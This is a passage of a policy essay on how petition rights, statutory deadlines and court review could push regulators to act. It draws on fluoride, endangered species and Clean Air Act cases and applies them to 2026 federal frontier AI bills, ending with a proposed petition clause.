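The finding depended heavily on the safety margin. The National Toxicology Program had concluded with moderate confidence that fluoride above 1.5 mg/L is associated with lower IQ in children, but it lacked enough evidence to say whether 0.7 mg/L has that effect.

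The Biden administration appealed three days before leaving office, and the Trump administration continued the appeal, according to *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case* (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026). On May 21, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out Chen's ruling. In its opinion, attached to Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the court accused him of "commandeering the case". Both sides had asked him to decide it on the evidence from the first trial, but he insisted on seeing the National Toxicology Program's review, which they had agreed not to use at that trial.

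The Ninth Circuit told Chen to rule again using only the first trial's evidence and to reconsider whether the petitioners have standing. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* calls the decision narrow because the panel did not decide whether fluoride at 0.7 mg/L is an unreasonable risk. In August 2026, the petitioners asked the Supreme Court to extend their deadline for seeking review to October 19.

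Under section 21, the petitioners got a reasoned answer in three months, far less than the nine and a half years EPA took over chlorpyrifos. But ten years after the petition, no court order requires EPA to do anything about fluoride. The litigation has also been expensive. In December 2025, before losing on appeal, the petitioners asked for $9.5 million in attorney fees, according to Law360's *Food & Water Watch, Inc. et al v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

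Chen now has to disregard a 2024 review and judge fluoride on evidence from 2020. Evidence that old would be nearly useless in a similar trial about an AI model.

Section 21 has worked better with ordinary review. In 2018 a group representing asbestos victims petitioned EPA to make companies report more about their use of asbestos. The group wanted to amend an existing rule, so it got arbitrary-and-capricious review instead of a new trial. Chen ruled for the group in December 2020, and EPA issued the reporting rule in July 2023, less than five years after the petition. The case was easier to win partly because the group asked only for information, but also because Chen did not have to decide how dangerous asbestos is.

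### Deadlines for endangered species

The Endangered Species Act adds deadlines to the ordinary APA petition. When someone petitions the Fish and Wildlife Service to protect a species, the Service has 90 days, "to the maximum extent practicable", to decide whether the petition contains enough evidence to justify a closer look. If it does, the Service must make one of three findings within 12 months of receiving the petition.

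| Finding | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Protection is not warranted | The petitioner can challenge the finding in court |
| Protection is warranted | The Service must promptly propose a rule |
| Protection is warranted, but more urgent listings preclude it | The Service must explain why, show that it is making progress on other species, and make a new finding every year |

The last of these lets the Service formally postpone protection, but the Service has to admit that the species needs it, name the competing work and defend the delay in court if someone sues. EPA, by contrast, put off regulating coal mines without having to say whether they endangered anyone.

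But the annual renewal can become routine. By 2010 about 250 species were on the waiting list, some for decades. In 2011 the Service settled lawsuits with WildEarth Guardians and the Center for Biological Diversity by promising to decide on all of them by 2016. Emily Puckett, Dylan Kesler and Noah Greenwald studied 1,338 species in 2016 and found a median wait of 12 years for protection, although the process should take about two.

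The polar bear petition moved faster because the bear's advocates kept suing. The Center petitioned in February 2005, and the Service listed the bear as threatened in May 2008, one day before a court's deadline. But the government ruled out using the listing to limit greenhouse gases, which was much of what the petitioners wanted.

### Suits over duties that leave no choice

The Clean Air Act lets any person sue EPA for failing to perform a duty that is "not discretionary with the Administrator". The challenger must give 60 days' notice, and a court can award legal fees. TSCA has a similar provision that also allows suits against companies that break some of its rules, according to J. J. Keller's *Judicial review and citizens actions*.

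The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years. EPA completed a review of its standards for airborne particles in 1987, so the next was due in 1992. The American Lung Association sued, and in 1994 a federal judge in Arizona ordered EPA to finish the review by a set date but did not tell it what to conclude. In 1997 EPA issued its first standards for fine particles, which can travel deep into the lungs.

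In *Sierra Club v. Thomas* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that a duty to act on time is nondiscretionary, and so enforceable by citizen suit, only if Congress set a deadline that a court can readily identify. A citizen suit could not have forced EPA to decide in 1999 whether greenhouse gases were dangerous, because section 202(a)(1) sets no deadline for that judgment.

### The wording that matters

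If Congress wanted a federal agency to set testing standards for frontier models, a few choices of wording in the statute would largely determine whether anyone could make the agency do so.

| Drafting choice | Leaves the agency free | Gives a court something to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | The agency "may" set standards | The agency "shall" set them |
| Deadline | Within a reasonable time | Within 180 days |
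| Trigger | When the agency considers standards appropriate | When evidence shows that a model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon |
| Reasons | A brief statement | A published finding that addresses the petitioner's main evidence |
| Right to sue | Whatever the APA allows | An express right to challenge a refusal or a missed deadline |
| Standard of review | Arbitrary and capricious | A fresh decision by the court |
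| Silence | The petition stays pending | The petitioner can sue at once, or a default rule takes effect |

Several of these choices are weak on their own. A deadline and a duty to publish reasons did not help the consumer group in *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole*, and an express right to sue did not help CREW once the election commissioners had cited their discretion. Congress could solve that problem by stating that courts may review a refusal whatever reasons the agency gives, but it can't exempt challengers from the standing requirement.

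What a statute says will happen if an agency doesn't act probably matters most when the agency doesn't want to regulate. In 1984 Congress told EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste by a series of deadlines. If EPA missed the last one, in May 1990, companies could no longer dump the remaining wastes on land. Lawyers call this kind of provision a "hammer". It gave the waste industry a strong reason to want the rules finished, and EPA completed the last large group that month.

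A hammer provision for AI could require developers to hire an outside laboratory before releasing a new frontier model if the agency has no testing standards by a set date. A court could then enforce that default without supervising the agency. But a crude default could do harm for years, and an agency that liked it might deliberately miss the deadline, so Congress would have to choose a default it could tolerate.

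### The federal bills of 2026

Members of Congress have put forward three major frontier AI bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Like any agency, the regulator would have to answer rulemaking petitions under the APA unless the law exempted it, as Congress did for export controls.

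Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and three colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act in July as H.R. 9925 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*), and Trahan has since revised it. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) gives an Under Secretary of Commerce several firm duties. One is that the official "shall issue" minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment. If the official missed that deadline, a person with standing could sue under section 706(1) of the APA.

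The Under Secretary must also make every regulation "in accordance with section 553 of title 5", the part of the APA that contains the right to petition, but section 3 of the bill sets no deadline for answering a petition. The Under Secretary must review the framework requirements every year, so a court could order a missing review. Updates are required only "as the Under Secretary determines to be necessary or appropriate", which would make it very hard for a court to order one.

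The duty to give reasons in section 3 favors developers who want fewer models covered. The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether to raise it and "publish the determination and its basis", so these developers regularly get reasons for a refusal. Someone who asked the Under Secretary to cover a dangerous model just under the threshold would be told that the bill gives no power to do so.

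Under the July bill, private "independent verification organizations" would assess the largest developers. The Under Secretary would have to write rules listing "findings that require" revoking an organization's license, such as a finding that models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous. These rules would create a real duty to revoke, but only after the Under Secretary made such a finding. Justice Scalia's objection in *Massachusetts* applies here too, because a duty to act on a judgment does not oblige the official to make one.

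Rep. Trahan's office explains that a developer who received an emergency order could get a fast hearing, where the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. These steps protect developers from too much regulation. A hospital that wanted the Secretary to issue an order would need the statute to require one. If the statute provides only that the Secretary "may" act, the *Chaney* presumption would probably defeat the hospital's suit.

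The July bill also includes a confidential channel for incident reports from any "member of the public", as quoted in *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Being allowed to submit a report does not by itself entitle the sender to a reply.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under licensing, a developer that gets no answer can't release its model, whereas agency silence usually lets a release go ahead. A competitor or a hospital with standing could also challenge an approval, which is usually easier than challenging a failure to act. Congress could undo this advantage with a clause that treated applications as approved if the agency missed its deadline.

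The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It would let CAISI, the federal center that tests models, require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" (quoted by Hashim and colleagues). This would be an extraordinary power, but CAISI would not have to use it. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so injured people would depend less on a regulator. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

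In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" but do not mention petitions or lawsuits by the public. Representative Don Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text. They could therefore add a deadline for answering petitions without reopening an agreed bill.

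### Do outsiders choose worse priorities?

Critics of petition rights fear that whoever files the most petitions will set an agency's agenda. This happened to the Fish and Wildlife Service. Between 2007 and 2010, petitioners asked it to protect more than 1,230 species, nearly as many as it had listed in the previous 30 years. One petition from the Center for Biological Diversity covered 404 species. The Service asked Congress to cap its spending on petitions to keep money for other work.

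The best evidence on the quality of those requests comes from two studies by Eric Biber and Berry Brosi. *Officious Intermeddlers or Citizen Experts?* (2010) compared species that outsiders had pressed the Service to protect, through petitions or lawsuits, with species the Service had chosen itself, and found that the outsiders' species were at least as threatened. Their 2012 follow-up in *Science* used the Service's own scores for how endangered each of 913 listed species was. Species whose listing began with a citizen petition were significantly more threatened on average, and also more likely to conflict with development projects.

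That conflict may arise because campaigners choose species in order to block construction, as their critics say, or because officials avoid species whose protection would anger developers. The second would be a mild form of capture, in which an agency serves the industry it is meant to regulate. Whatever the campaigners' motives, the threat scores are evidence against the idea that they chose species with weak claims to protection.

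But the 2012 study covers only species that the Service eventually listed, so it offers little evidence about the weak petitions that the Service rejected or the staff time they used. It supports letting outsiders make proposals and the agency screen them more than letting a judge decide. An AI agency would also have nothing like the Service's threat scores, so it would have a harder time telling good petitions from bad ones.

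Deadline suits may distort priorities less than critics think. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that nine of the 32 major rules EPA had issued over five years followed settlements of deadline suits. The settlements set schedules but left the rules' content to EPA, and EPA officials said the settlements mostly affected the office that sets air quality standards. But a new AI regulator might be no bigger than that one office, so a few lawsuits could take up all its time.

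Developers could use the same rights. Coinbase and the electric utilities that petitioned over coal ash both wanted rules that suited them better. An AI company with a large legal department could file repeated petitions to weaken a testing standard, and a small agency would have to answer each one on time.

### Bias, secrecy and the limits of judges

Supporters of review argue that regulators lean toward doing nothing because companies complain loudly about a rule, while the people the rule might save don't know who they are. The long delays over chlorpyrifos and hexavalent chromium fit this explanation. Federal officials have sometimes acted on AI, however. In June 2026 they cut off access to two Anthropic models almost overnight, and by early December the White House had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The larger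 problem with federal AI policy this year has been that officials seldom explain their actions or their inaction.

Protect Democracy, which is suing to obtain the White House testing framework, alleges that the government could be using it to hide corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A duty to publish reasons would help address this concern. A statute could go further than a records request by requiring the agency to write down why it let a model go ahead and publish a version without the sensitive details.

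Some of the evidence would have to stay secret. If the government has tested whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, it can't publish the results in the Federal Register. Courts can partly handle this. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to sell its wind farms near a US Navy site, and the D.C. Circuit held that it was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it but not the classified evidence. A judge reviewing an agency's refusal to regulate AI could read a classified annex in private. But the petitioner couldn't point out mistakes in an annex it hadn't seen, so the judge would hear only one side on what might be the most important evidence.

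A full trial would make this worse, because experts would have to testify and answer questions about the dangerous details. Chen's difficulties with fluoride also suggest that judges are poorly placed to follow science that is still changing. They must rely on the evidence the parties give them, and can't wait for a better study as an agency can. Section 21's one advantage over ordinary review is that an agency can't defeat a suit with a well-written letter. For AI, that advantage probably doesn't justify a trial that could outlast several generations of models.

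Critics also argue that court review slows rulemaking by making agencies defensive. Jason and Susan Yackee tested this with Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990 and found the evidence for serious delay "mixed and relatively weak". But they studied rulemaking procedures in general, and a duty to answer petitions could be more of a burden, particularly for a new office with few experts.

### A petition clause for an AI statute

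The endangered species model, with some changes, looks like the best fit. Congress could give the AI regulator 180 days to publish a finding on whether a petition shows a specified danger, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon. If the agency finds that it does, it would have to propose a rule within a year or name the more urgent work that prevents one. It could use that excuse only twice, so that petitions did not stay on a waiting list for decades. It could also answer similar petitions together, which would reduce the effect of any attempt to overwhelm it.

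Courts would review the findings for rationality and enforce the dates strictly, as the Tenth Circuit does. If the agency missed a date by more than 90 days, developers would by default need an outside test for that danger before each new release until the agency answered.

The biologists who petitioned for outside testing would then get a finding in about six months, by which time one or two new models would have been released. The agency could still conclude that their evidence was too weak, and a court would probably uphold that conclusion if the agency explained it carefully. But the agency could not cite a lack of staff as its reason for not acting without first deciding whether the danger was real.
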